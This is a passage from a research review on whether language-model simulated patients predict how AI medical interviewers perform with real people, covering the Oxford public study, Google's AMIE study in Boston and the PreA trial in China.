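All seven models lost between 15 and 25 points, and their conversations became 34 to 55% longer. In 44% of the failures, irrelevant talk had misled the model, as when a pneumonia patient's story about a family trip suggested a travel-related infection. In another 38%, the model had not clarified an everyday phrase such as "sugar problems".

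All of these models date from 2023 or 2024. The larger ones lost fewer points, and the best models of late 2026 might lose far fewer still. The researchers also chose how severe to make the noise. One problem alone lowered scores by 9.7 points, so the drop of 15 to 25 points is specific to the setting they chose, and real patients could be easier or harder.

### Four meanings of fidelity

Researchers often call a simulator faithful or valid, but they use these words for different properties.

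| Property | What a tester compares | Example of a result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the record | The patient's statements and the case profile | 98% of PatientSim's statements about items in the profile agreed with it |
| Adherence to persona | The patient's behaviour and the assigned character | Clinicians gave PatientSim high marks for portraying its personas |
| Realism | Simulated and real conversations, as a judge sees them | Judges in Matos and colleagues' study were right 55% of the time |
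| Predictive validity | Interviewers' scores with simulated and with real patients | Requires testing the same interviewers with both |

Benchmark developers often check only some of these. For TeleMedBench, Zhu and colleagues measured whether the simulated patient's replies agreed with the case record and whether it completed planned actions, such as raising a concern or sharing a file. In *TherapyGym* (2026), a person matched 40 simulated conversations to the profiles behind them, choosing from ten profiles each time, and got all 40 right. This shows that the profiles shaped the conversations, but real patients might be harder to match because they leave more out.

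A simulator can do well on the first three properties and still fail to predict results with patients. Suppose a tester compares two interviewers on headache cases (the figures here are invented). Interviewer A asks, "Was it sudden?" Interviewer B asks, "How long did it take from the first twinge to the worst pain?" The language model playing the patient has a profile that states how quickly the pain peaked, and it takes "sudden" in the medical sense, so it answers both questions correctly. Its worried tone suits its persona, and judges cannot distinguish its replies from a real patient's. With this simulator, A gives the right advice in 92% of cases and B in 90%.

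Real patients use the word "sudden" more loosely than simulated ones. Someone with a migraine may say yes because she felt fine at breakfast, and someone with a haemorrhage may say no because her neck had been stiff the day before. With real patients, A might be right 60% of the time and B 85%. The simulator ranked them in the wrong order, although each of its replies was accurate, in character and believable. The judges could not have noticed, because some patients do answer that way and the fault appears only in how often simulated patients understand a badly worded question.

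Checking a simulated patient's replies against the record can make the patient less realistic. Kyung and colleagues reviewed statements that an automatic check had marked as contradictions. In several, the simulated patient described a symptom as sudden or new although the record said it had begun days or weeks earlier. The researchers considered such descriptions often valid from the patient's point of view. Removing every such contradiction would also remove an ambiguity that interviewers must handle in practice.

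*The Average Patient* gives an example of how believable simulated patients can distort a test. An AI agent interviewed the patients and estimated how severe their condition was. It placed about a quarter of them in the right severity band when the simulator was given only a severity level, and about half when the simulator was given a real person's symptoms. The patients simulated from a severity level alone also had nearly every symptom, so the test could not show whether the agent would recognise that a symptom was absent.

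Evidence on predictive validity has to come from people. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that chatbots with 95% accuracy in the laboratory did much worse with volunteers.

### One model in several roles

The problem gets worse when the same model, or models from the same family, fill more than one role in a test. Mohammadi and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Terra as the patient, the interviewer and the diagnostician in their main simulated comparison. In TeleMedBench, Gemini-3.8-Flash played the patients and was also one of the interviewers tested. In VeriSim, Llama 3.1 70B played the patients, checked their replies and was one of the interviewers tested.

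When copies of one model play both the patient and the interviewer, they have learned the same things about each disease, including any errors. Suppose the model has wrongly learned that haemorrhage headaches always start at the back of the head. When the record doesn't mention location, the simulated patient says that the pain is at the back. The interviewer treats this as evidence of haemorrhage and gets the diagnosis right. The error raises the interviewer's score in this test, but would lower it with a real haemorrhage patient whose pain is at the front. If the model also grades the interview, it may give credit for questions based on the same error, which adds to the general doubts about model graders.

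A simulated patient may also respond better to an AI interviewer's way of writing than to a clinician's. In PatientSim, the clinicians asked shorter questions than GPT-4o-mini did and got shorter answers from the simulated patients. A clinician who types "Any fever?" may therefore learn less than a model that writes two careful sentences. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) used the same simulator, with the same settings, for the AI and human consultations so that both faced the same cases. The simulator may still have responded better to one kind of interviewer than to the other.

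Training an interviewer with a simulator adds another kind of circularity. In reinforcement learning, a system practises and adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher score, so it learns whatever works on the simulated patient, including habits that wouldn't work on a person. In the simulator from *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), a language model judges how well the interviewer has communicated after each turn and updates the patient's mood and reliability, so good rapport can change the patient's answers. An interviewer may learn to build rapport, or it may learn the phrases that this particular model rewards. The final evaluation used new cases but the same simulator, so either would raise the score.

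Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues partly separated the two. They trained a Gemini interviewer on 57,000 generated cases, with Gemini also playing the patients. On new cases with difficult patients, the share with a good diagnosis rose from 81% to 88%, and the interviewer missed 31% fewer warning signs. It also improved on AgentClinic, which one of the researchers had helped to build, and on CRAFT-MD, which came from another team, so it had probably learned more than the quirks of one simulator. In blinded comparisons, clinicians preferred the trained interviewer's consultations in 87.6% of 97 cases. But the patients in those tests were still language models, and the researchers say a study with real patients is still needed.

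The woman with swollen lips shows how such training might go wrong. She is polite, gives short answers and names her pill when asked directly. An interviewer that practises on thousands of patients like her will learn to ask follow-up questions, which is useful. It may also learn that asking more questions always helps and has no downside, whereas a real patient who has answered 20 questions on a phone may close the app.

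Testers can look for circularity by changing the model that plays the patient. When Mansouri and colleagues replaced Llama with Qwen as both patient and checker, the rate of invented symptoms rose only from 6.7% to 7.1%. The ranking in Shin and colleagues' psychiatric benchmark did change when another model took over as patient and judge, so it depends partly on the simulator. A stable ranking is more reassuring, but models from different companies can share a fault. All 17 models in *The Average Patient* produced patients who were too much alike, so an interviewer could do well with all of them without being tested on a patient with an unusual mix of symptoms.

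## Whether results with simulated patients predict results with people

The direct way to test whether simulated patients predict results with people is to give both groups the same cases, have them consult the same AI systems, and compare their scores. Bean, Payne and colleagues made this comparison with members of the British public in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). The simulated patients did much better than the people, and their scores poorly predicted how people did on each case.

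### The experiment with people

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right disposition for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms, and their combined lists became the answer key. In one scenario, similar to the case of the woman with the kettle, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Each scenario also included irrelevant details about the patient's life, so participants had to work out what mattered.

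Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults role-played up to two scenarios each in an online study. They chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a trusted website such as the NHS's. Each group produced 600 responses.

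When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, as in a static test, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right disposition in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right disposition in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right disposition about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

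The scoring may explain part of the gap on conditions. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the key, which favors long lists, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. List length can't explain the gap on disposition, because everyone had to choose one of five options.

### Where the information was lost

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and got narrow answers. One seems to have held back information on purpose, to check the model's suggestions against it.

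The models also made mistakes. Two participants with the haemorrhage scenario described their symptoms in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of conversations, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. The average, 68.6%, is 26 points lower than when the models were given the full scenario. Participants included a relevant condition in their answers less often still, by at least another 34 points. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. Participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones, as 38.7% of the conditions they listed were correct.

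Better questioning could have prevented only the first of these losses. If a perfect interviewer had raised the share of conversations with a relevant suggestion from 68.6% to 94.9%, and participants had still adopted suggestions at the same rate, at most 48% of them would have named a relevant condition, roughly the same as in the control group. The explanation at the end of the interview matters as much as the questions when a system advises patients directly. The second loss matters much less when the system prepares a history for a doctor, because the doctor reads the output.

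### The same experiment with simulated users

The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o. They told it that it was a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario, and asked it to use everyday language, keep its messages fairly short and invent no symptoms. It consulted each of the three models ten times about each scenario, for a total of 300 conversations. It answered the same two questions as the participants at the end of each conversation.

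| | Models given the full scenario | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right disposition | 56.3% | 57.3% | under 44.2% |
| At least one relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | under 34.5% |

*Results from Bean and colleagues. The first two columns are averages over the three models, and the last gives an upper limit for all three groups.*

On disposition, the simulated users did as well as models that had read the whole scenario, so having to hold a conversation did not reduce their accuracy, but it reduced people's by at least 12 points. On naming relevant conditions, the simulated users lost a little over half as much accuracy as people did. A developer who relied on the simulation would have overestimated people's accuracy by at least 13 points on disposition and at least 26 points on conditions.

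GPT-4o's own medical knowledge may have raised these scores. Telling a model that it has no medical knowledge doesn't remove that knowledge, and GPT-4o gave the final answers even when it had consulted Llama 3 or Command R+. A human participant who didn't know what a subarachnoid haemorrhage was could not draw on such knowledge.

The simulated users also varied far less than people. In 26 of the 30 pairs of scenario and model, either all ten simulated users chose the right disposition or none did.

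### What a slope of 0.33 means

Simulated users' average scores can be too high and still be useful if the scores are lower on the cases that people find hard. To check this, Bean and colleagues plotted people's accuracy on each scenario against simulated users' accuracy and fitted a straight line. The slope is how many points people's accuracy rises, on average, for each extra point of simulated accuracy. A simulator that matched people exactly would have a slope of 1.

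This invented example has a slope of 0.33:

| Scenario | Simulated users right | People right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 60% |
| B | 100% | 46% |
| C | 0% | 30% |
| D | 0% | 10% |

People average 53% on the two scenarios that simulated users always get right and 20% on the two they always get wrong, a gap of 33 points compared with 100 in the simulation. The simulation correctly identifies the harder pair, but it doesn't show that people do better on A than on B, and it makes B look safe even though more than half of people get it wrong.

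For disposition, the slopes in the real data were 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Command R+. For conditions, the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so people did no better on scenarios where simulated users succeeded than on scenarios where simulated users failed.

Correlation measures how closely points follow a line, so it can be strong even when the slope is low. In the invented example the correlation is 0.89, and the slope is low because simulated scores are spread much more widely than human ones. Bean and colleagues call their simulation weakly predictive on disposition, but if the margins they give (0.33 ± 0.25, for instance) are 95% intervals, the correlations were roughly 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. These estimates are very imprecise because there were only ten scenarios, and the interval for Command R+ easily includes zero. Still, the simulation may have been better at finding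 scenarios where people struggle with disposition than the slopes suggest, though it was useless for estimating how often they would fail. On conditions, it was no good for either purpose.

The slopes also compare scenarios rather than systems. A developer choosing between two systems wants to know whether the one that does better with simulated users will also do better with people. Three systems are too few to tell, because random guessing would rank them correctly one time in six.

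Exam scores were no better at predicting how people would do. Bean and colleagues picked 236 licensing-exam questions on the same conditions as their scenarios. Models scored over 80% on the questions for some scenarios, while people using those models scored below 20% on the scenarios themselves. The researchers registered their plan for the human experiment in advance, but added the simulation and the exam comparison later to help explain the results.

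### Objections to the experiment

The three models were more than two years old by late 2026, and newer ones might explain themselves better or ask more questions without prompting. Bean and colleagues accept that their results are a lower bound on performance. They say newer models will probably do better on medical benchmarks, but nobody knows whether people using them will also do better or whether the gap between benchmark results and users' results will widen.

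A large trial in China could help settle this. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* describes 6,360 people who each read one of 48 vignettes, made a first guess, and then revised it using either DeepSeek or a search engine. The researchers also tested four models alone and 33 doctors on the same vignettes. The registration lists the trial as completed but gives no results. The trial used DeepSeek's v3 and r1, which are newer than the Oxford models but no longer current.

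The Oxford models were also general assistants with no instructions to take a history, so the participants led the conversation. This objection matters a great deal here because an AI interviewer is meant to ask for what patients leave out. Bean and colleagues similarly write that doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms are important, and that AI systems for patients will need similar skills.

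A trial in Lahore tests that idea directly. According to Tundra Space's *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, 220 people will work through medical scenarios with either the standard version of GPT-4o or a modified one. The modified version must ask clarifying questions before it suggests anything, then list the possible conditions, how likely each is, and what to do. Because it changes both the questioning and the explanation, a better result would not show which change had helped. The trial began in July 2026 and should finish a year later.

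Researchers in Beijing plan to train the users instead. Tundra Space's *Improving the Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* describes a trial with 525 people, some of whom will learn a three-minute method for describing symptoms before they use ChatGPT, Gemini or sources without AI. As of June 2026, the trial had not started recruiting. None of the three registrations mentions simulated patients, so these trials can update the Oxford experiment's results with people but not its comparison with simulation.

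The simulator was crude, with a paragraph of instructions and no persona or rules about disclosure. Bean and colleagues answer that they adapted it from CRAFT-MD, which they describe as the state of the art for simulated medical conversations. Simulators have since become more elaborate, and many of the new patients are harder to interview. In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues, 2026), simulated patients with depression answered questions from a program that helps to choose an antidepressant. The program's first choice of medical concept was right 81.9% of the time when the patients had good health literacy and 47.6% when they had little. Mansouri and colleagues found that the score of BioMistral-7B, a small medical model, fell from 64.2% to 41.8% when patients became harder to understand, despite its medical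 training.

Making simulated patients harder to interview would bring their scores closer to people's, but wouldn't necessarily make those scores better predictions. Suppose a tester made the simulated users confused enough to lower their score for conditions by 26 points in every Oxford scenario. Their average would roughly match people's, but the slopes would still be about zero, because subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change which scenarios look hard. The predictions would improve only if the added confusion affected the same cases and systems as real patients' confusion does.

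Some developers base simulated users on the behaviour of actual users. In *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026), local experts compared simulated users with earlier conversations from three WhatsApp health chatbots in India, Kenya and South Africa, and revised them until they seemed representative. Since simulated users tend to be too cooperative by default, the researchers told them to push back and play down symptoms. The chatbots recognised emergencies at first but withdrew their warnings when the user made light of them. One agreed that a mother could wait until morning to take her child to a clinic, although the child had an ear infection and had developed a bad headache and sensitivity to light. A developer should fix that fault however rarely it occurs. The experts' judgment is evidence that the simulated users were realistic, but the researchers did not test whether failure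 rates in the simulation matched those among real users.

Finally, the participants were not ill. They worked from a written account of their symptoms and would earn £2.25 whether or not they chose well. Someone with a real headache has a much stronger reason to describe it fully, and knows things about it that no vignette mentions, but may also be too frightened or too sick to type a clear message. The Oxford experiment therefore compares simulated patients with people playing patients. If real patients describe their symptoms better than role-playing participants do, simulated patients may be more realistic than the experiment suggests.

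Bean and colleagues reply that vignettes kept participants safe, and that testing should move to more realistic conditions once models succeed with vignettes. This is a sensible rule for protecting patients, but it assumes that success with role-playing participants is a reasonable requirement, and nobody has shown how well results with role-players predict results with patients either.

### Simulated customers and searchers

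Researchers who build AI agents for customer service have faced the same problem, but can study it more easily because they can recruit members of the public as realistic customers, without needing people who are ill. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative, wrote too much alike and showed too little frustration. Agents succeeded more often and received more favourable feedback with simulated customers than with people.

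Simulated users can make a system look better or worse than it is. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria try an agent on shopping tasks. Simulated customers made the agent look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones, so a tester could not correct the scores by subtracting a fixed amount. Success rates varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer. The simulated customers were the worst substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American English. A medical simulator with the same weakness could predict results well on average and still miss failures among patients whom health services already serve badly.

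*SimEval-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026) tested whether simulated search-engine users that a classifier finds hard to distinguish from people are also better at ranking search systems. It found almost no correlation (0.09). Similarity in how far down the results simulated and real users clicked was more informative, though its correlation with ranking quality was still a modest 0.43. Searching for a web page is very different from describing a headache, but the finding is a reason not to treat a judge's failure to spot a simulated patient as evidence that scores obtained with that patient will hold up with real people.

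### The same students with two kinds of patient

A trial at Chiba University Hospital in Japan kept the interviewers the same and changed the patient, the reverse of the usual arrangement. Yanagita (2026) had 48 fifth-year medical students interview a human patient actor and a text-based patient played by GPT-4o, in random order and at least three days apart. The students took histories for two cases, depression and appendicitis, with both the actor and GPT-4o. Two specialists rated the interviews.

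The students scored 23.9 on average with the human and 22.7 with the AI. The difference is about 70% of a standard deviation, the typical spread between students, and it appeared in the ratings for both history-taking and overall competence. But the students reported engaging more actively in history-taking with the AI patient.

Interviewers scored lower with the simulated patient in this trial, whereas in the Oxford experiment simulated patients made the models' advice look more useful than it was. Yanagita suggests that typing and the lack of facial expressions and gestures may explain the lower scores. Typing also put doctors at a disadvantage in Google's studies of AMIE. Because no human actor answered by text, the trial cannot separate the effect of typing from the effect of the AI patient. The raters could presumably also tell which kind of patient was interviewed, since one format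 produced a video and the other a chat log.

The published figures also give a rough answer to a question closer to predictive validity: did the students who did best with the AI patient also do best with the human? If *r* is the correlation between a student's two scores, then

SD²(difference) = SD²(human) + SD²(AI) − 2*r* × SD(human) × SD(AI)

Both sets of scores had a standard deviation of 1.7, and the test statistic Yanagita reports implies a standard deviation of about 2.3 for the differences between each student's two scores. That gives a correlation (*r*) of about 0.07 between the two scores, though rounding means it could be anywhere from about −0.03 to 0.15. A student's score with the AI patient therefore barely predicted their score with the human.

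The AI patient may not have caused the low correlation. All the students were at the same stage of training, so they may have differed little in skill, and two short cases measure skill poorly. Scores from two sessions with human actors might have correlated almost as weakly. To interpret a low correlation, a tester needs to know how consistent the human results are from one session to another.

### How to test predictive validity properly

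A proper test would run each of many AI interviewers with both simulated and real patients, and measure how well the scores with simulated patients predict the scores with real ones. It would need enough systems to measure the correlation with useful precision. With 12 systems, an observed correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.42 to 0.94. With 30, the interval narrows to about 0.62 to 0.90. The systems should come from several companies, because a dozen versions of one model may behave similarly.

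Some of the AI versions tested should have known faults. One version might be instructed never to ask when a symptom began, and another might stop after three questions. If the version that never asks about onset does as well as the others with simulated headache patients but worse with real ones, the simulated patients are revealing too much without being asked.

Simulated and real patients must have the same mix of illnesses, or a difference in scores may only reflect a difference in cases. The simplest way to match them is to build each simulated patient from a real one. After a patient has talked to an AI interviewer, a clinician would take a full history using a fixed list of questions, and the simulator would work from that history. Researchers would withhold the AI's transcript from the simulator because it would lack answers to any questions the interviewer failed to ask. They would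 also withhold the final diagnosis, which could skew the simulator's answers to fit. They would have to settle the simulator's design before they saw any results from real patients.

Each real patient should talk to only one system, chosen at random. Once an interviewer has asked a patient how quickly her headache came on, she knows that this matters and will probably tell the next interviewer without being asked. Every system can interview every simulated patient, because the tester can erase the conversation and start again.

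The human side of the comparison therefore needs many patients. Measuring accuracy of around 70% to within 5 points either way takes about 320 patients per system, or nearly 3,900 for 12 systems. A smaller study could make a good simulator look poor. If the systems' true accuracy has a standard deviation of 8 points and each system is tested on 50 patients, chance variation in the human scores would limit even a perfect simulator to an average correlation of about 0.78 with those scores. With 320 patients per system, the limit would be about 0.95. Researchers can estimate this limit by splitting each system's patients into two random halves and checking how well the scores from the two halves agree.

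Rankings and absolute error rates need separate comparisons. For rankings, the researchers would correlate the systems' scores with simulated patients and their scores with real ones. For error rates, they would fit a line relating simulated to real results for most of the systems, use it to predict how the remaining ones do with real patients, and measure how far off the predictions are. They should repeat this for missed emergencies, which would mean recruiting extra emergency patients. A simulator that ranks systems well but gets their error rates wrong could help a developer choose which version to put into a trial, though it could not replace the trial.

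Comparing the conversations themselves would help to explain any mismatch. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) proposes measuring how much of the important information comes from the user and how much from the AI agent. If *u* is the user's share, the measure is the ratio

ρ = [*u*_sim / (1 − *u*_sim)] / [*u*_real / (1 − *u*_real)]

and a value of 1 means that simulated and real users contribute equally. In a medical interview nearly all the facts come from the patient, so a more useful version would let *u* be the share of important facts that patients volunteer before anyone asks. If simulated patients volunteered 80% and real ones 50%, ρ would be 4, and the simulator would be making the interviewer's job too easy.

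Real patients can safely test even faulty systems if the AI only takes a history before an ordinary appointment and neither the patient nor the clinician acts on its conclusions. But such a study can't measure whether patients understand and follow the AI's advice, and in the Oxford experiment more accuracy was lost at that stage than during the questioning. Role-playing participants can supply some of this evidence much more cheaply. At Oxford's rates, 600 responses for each of 12 systems would cost about £8,100 in participants' fees. Comparing these results with those from simulated users would show whether simulations predict how role-players do across many systems. Including the same systems in the clinic study would show whether either method predicts results with patients.

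Any link between simulated and real scores would hold only for systems not trained on the simulator. If developers trained systems on it, researchers would have to test the link again with those systems and new patients.

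## Studies in clinics with real patients

In two studies published in 2026, a language model interviewed real patients shortly before they saw a doctor. In Boston, physicians watched Google's AMIE interview 100 patients and never had to stop a conversation. The study also compared AMIE's diagnoses with the patients' final ones, but its patients were few and carefully selected. In western China, a randomised trial with a much broader group of more than 2,000 patients found that specialists finished their consultations faster when a chatbot had taken a history first. The trial did not check whether the diagnoses were right.

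### A patient's route through the Boston study

Brodeur and colleagues ran their study from April to November 2025 at a Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center primary care practice with about 40,000 patients. Google's parent company paid for it. A preprint appeared in March 2026, and Schaekermann (2026) announced the journal publication that October in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*.

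When a patient books an urgent appointment about a cough, for example, clinic staff first check that she does not need emergency care. A research coordinator then sends her an information sheet through the practice's online portal, phones to invite her, and has her sign a consent form online. The researchers offer her $25 to talk to AMIE, or $50 if she joins after slow recruitment led them to raise the payment.

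Up to five days before the appointment, the patient opens a chat window on her computer and shares her screen over a video call with one of seven supervising physicians. The supervisor turns off the camera and microphone and watches her type. The supervisor must stop the chat if anyone is at immediate risk of harm, the AI has seriously upset the patient, the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or the patient asks to stop.

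When the chat ends, the supervisor rejoins the call to answer questions and correct any mistakes AMIE made. Research staff email the transcript and a summary to the clinician the patient is due to see, who is never the supervisor. Eight weeks after the visit, three doctors read the patient's medical records to decide on a final diagnosis.

| Stage | Number | Why others dropped out |
|---|---|---|
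| Urgent visits scheduled at the practice | 1,452 | |
| Patients who agreed by phone | 140 | Ineligible, not reached or unwilling |
| Started the chat | 114 | 20 did not complete the consent form; 6 missed the chat |
| Finished the chat | 100 | 7 had technical problems or departed from the protocol; 5 met system failures; 2 turned out to be ineligible |
| Also saw the clinician, and analysed | 98 | 1 was outside the state; 1 had recovered |

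*Flow of patients through the Boston study.*

The study accepted only adults who were already registered with the practice, had English recorded as their main language, and had a single complaint. They also needed a laptop or desktop computer; a phone was not enough. The hospital's ethics board ruled out patients known to be pregnant. The researchers excluded mental health complaints because they had not tested AMIE on these in simulations.

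Two patients passed this screening and then had to leave during the chat, one because of a pregnancy-related concern and the other because of a mental health concern. Both wanted to discuss something other than the complaint in their booking record. Benchmarks that supply the patient's complaint in advance cannot test whether an interviewer would discover this.

### Safety and accuracy in Boston

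No supervisor stopped a chat, but some had to correct or add to what AMIE had said. The preprint describes three cases. In one, AMIE had placed a past operation in the future. In another, the supervisor clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third, the supervisor asked about symptoms and ruled out a possible emergency. The *Lancet* version gives a higher count. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats and noted one made-up statement.

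The possible emergency is the most worrying of these cases. The right advice depended on one question about symptoms, as it did for the woman with the kettle. AMIE left the matter unresolved, and a physician in Boston had to settle it. The study still counts that chat among those with no safety stop. In a group this small, zero safety stops also cannot rule out a serious error in one or two chats per hundred.

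AMIE's first choice matched the final diagnosis in 55 of the 98 cases (56%). The final diagnosis was among its first three choices in 75% of cases and among its first seven in 90%, counting near matches as correct. In Google's video study with patient actors, AMIE's first diagnosis was correct in 91% of cases. That figure is not directly comparable with the 56%, because the video version could see and hear the actors and the cases had clear diagnoses. Still, the 35-point gap is a good reason not to use accuracy with actors to predict accuracy with patients.

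Eight physicians also graded AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans against those of the clinicians who saw the patients, without being told which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how safe and appropriate the plans were, but they rated the clinicians' plans significantly more practical and cost-effective. Two of the Google researchers, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, write in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (2026) that they expected this, because AMIE could not examine patients or read their records, and the clinicians knew what their own clinic could offer.

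The comparison was uneven in other ways. The clinicians received AMIE's list of possible diagnoses before the visit, so their own lists may resemble AMIE's partly because they had read it. To hide which list was which, the researchers cut both to the same length, which usually meant shortening AMIE's. This worked only partly, since the graders made a guess about the source in 84% of cases, and about 70% of those guesses were right (59% of all cases).

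The graders rarely found fault with AMIE's questioning. They judged the past medical history inadequate in two cases, the family history in four and the medication history in one. However, they could not tell from the transcripts what a skipped question would have revealed.

Brodeur and colleagues also tracked AMIE's list of diagnoses from turn to turn. AMIE grew more confident as the interviews went on, and its uncertainty fell by a similar amount whether or not it ended with the right diagnosis. Neither its confidence nor the entropy of its list was related to accuracy. An interviewer that stopped when its uncertainty was low enough would therefore be just as likely to stop on a wrong diagnosis. The interviews that ended with the right diagnosis already had more accurate lists after the first turn, and further questions improved the lists only in those interviews.

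### What a supervised study without a comparison group can show

The Boston study had a single-arm design, meaning that every patient used AMIE. Such a study can show that patients are willing and able to finish the interview and that obvious, frequent faults are absent. With no comparison group, however, it cannot show whether patients fared better or worse than they would have without AMIE. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam accept that the study supports no quantitative claim about AMIE's benefit over the clinic's normal routine.

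The title of Google's October announcement suggests that AI could improve relationships between patients and physicians, but this claim has the same weakness. In interviews, ten clinicians said that patients arrived better organised and that visits left more time for discussion. They were comparing these visits with their memories of others, and the researchers had chosen them because they had seen the most patients in the study. Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits, and in 16 of those 60 they had not had a chance to read the AMIE material. They found it helpful in 33 of the other 44 visits, unhelpful in four and somewhat harmful in one. For more than half of the 98 visits, then, there is no evidence that the clinician read the material.

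Supervision also affects how to interpret the safety results, because the absence of harm in Boston is a result for AMIE and a physician together. Suppose AMIE wrongly tells a patient that his chest pain can wait until his appointment. The supervisor corrects this in the debrief, and the patient goes to hospital and recovers. A patient using AMIE alone would have stayed at home. For anyone considering unsupervised use, the six corrections are therefore more informative than the absence of stops, though they include only the mistakes that a supervisor noticed.

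The patients' opinions are also hard to interpret. Their attitudes towards AI improved after the chat, but they filled in the survey after the debrief, so a physician's reassurance may have contributed. The patients also knew that someone was watching, and Brodeur and colleagues suggest this probably discouraged them from challenging AMIE with things they had read online. Such challenges can make a language model's answers less safe.

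After the study's first 50 encounters, AMIE had become so slow that the researchers replaced its base model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, expecting little loss of quality. But the published accuracy figures combine the two versions, each used with about 50 patients. With groups that small, the accuracy of their first diagnoses would have to differ by about 20 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant.

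The study provides some evidence on how well patient actors stand in for patients. Physicians rated AMIE's conversations with real patients more highly than physicians had rated its earlier conversations with actors, although the earlier conversations used an older version of AMIE. The patients rated AMIE lower than the actors had, especially on trust. Fewer than half thought that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy. Actors have no private information at stake, so it is unsurprising that their ratings of trust were a poor guide to those of patients.

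### The PreA trial

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested a chatbot called PreA at two large hospitals in western China. Many patients there see a specialist without first seeing a general practitioner, so the specialist starts with almost no information. PreA, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, takes a history by voice or text in eight to ten turns. It then writes a report with the history, one to three possible diagnoses and suggested tests.

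Between February and April 2025, the researchers approached patients in the waiting rooms of 111 specialists in 24 fields. They randomly assigned 2,138 people to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or not use it, and analysed results for 2,069 of them. About a fifth of the participants were relatives or other carers. The specialists read each report on the patient's phone just before the consultation, which was meant to stop them from copying it into their notes. For patients who had not used PreA, the report gave only age and sex.

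| | Without PreA | PreA used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Length of consultation | 4.41 minutes | 3.14 minutes |
| Specialist's time reading the report | 0.07 minutes | 0.25 minutes |
| Patient's time with the chatbot | None | 3.51 minutes |
| Specialist's rating of the report's help in coordinating care (1 to 5) | 1.73 | 3.69 |
| Patient's rating of ease of communication (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.99 |

*Average results from Tao and colleagues. The reading time for PreA reports also includes patients who had staff help.*

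PreA improved all three of the trial's primary outcomes, which were the length of the consultation and the two ratings. Consultations were 28.7% shorter (95% confidence interval 22.7 to 34.8%). When the time spent reading the report is included, the reduction in specialists' time falls to about 24%. Patients spent a total of 6.65 minutes with the chatbot and specialist, compared with 4.41 minutes with the specialist alone. Most of them would have been sitting in a waiting room anyway, so the extra time may have inconvenienced them little.

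Patients who used PreA also rated their specialist as more attentive and were more satisfied with the visit. The participating specialists saw 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for similar colleagues outside the trial, and their patients did not wait longer. But specialists were not randomly assigned to the trial, so those who took part may already have worked faster.

Patients using PreA did equally well with and without staff help. Tao and colleagues conclude that PreA can operate autonomously, but the result shows only that patients could use it without help, since a specialist still saw each patient a few minutes later.

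### Why a shorter visit is hard to interpret

A good history and a bad one can both shorten a consultation, and either would count as a success in the trial. Suppose the woman with the kettle used PreA while waiting to see a neurologist. If PreA's report shows that her pain peaked within a minute, the neurologist can skip several questions and order a scan. If the report lists a bad headache, nausea and a history of migraine but leaves out the onset, the neurologist may also skip several questions and prescribe painkillers.

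Basu (2026), in *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a commentary on the trial, points out that consultations of four and a half minutes were already very short, and that nobody can infer from their length whether cutting them further makes diagnosis safer or more accurate. The trial did not compare diagnoses with a reference standard or measure repeat visits, time to the correct diagnosis or harm to patients. Basu considers the shorter consultations the most robust of the three main results because they come from hospital and system records, while the other two are ratings by people who knew whether the patient had used a chatbot.

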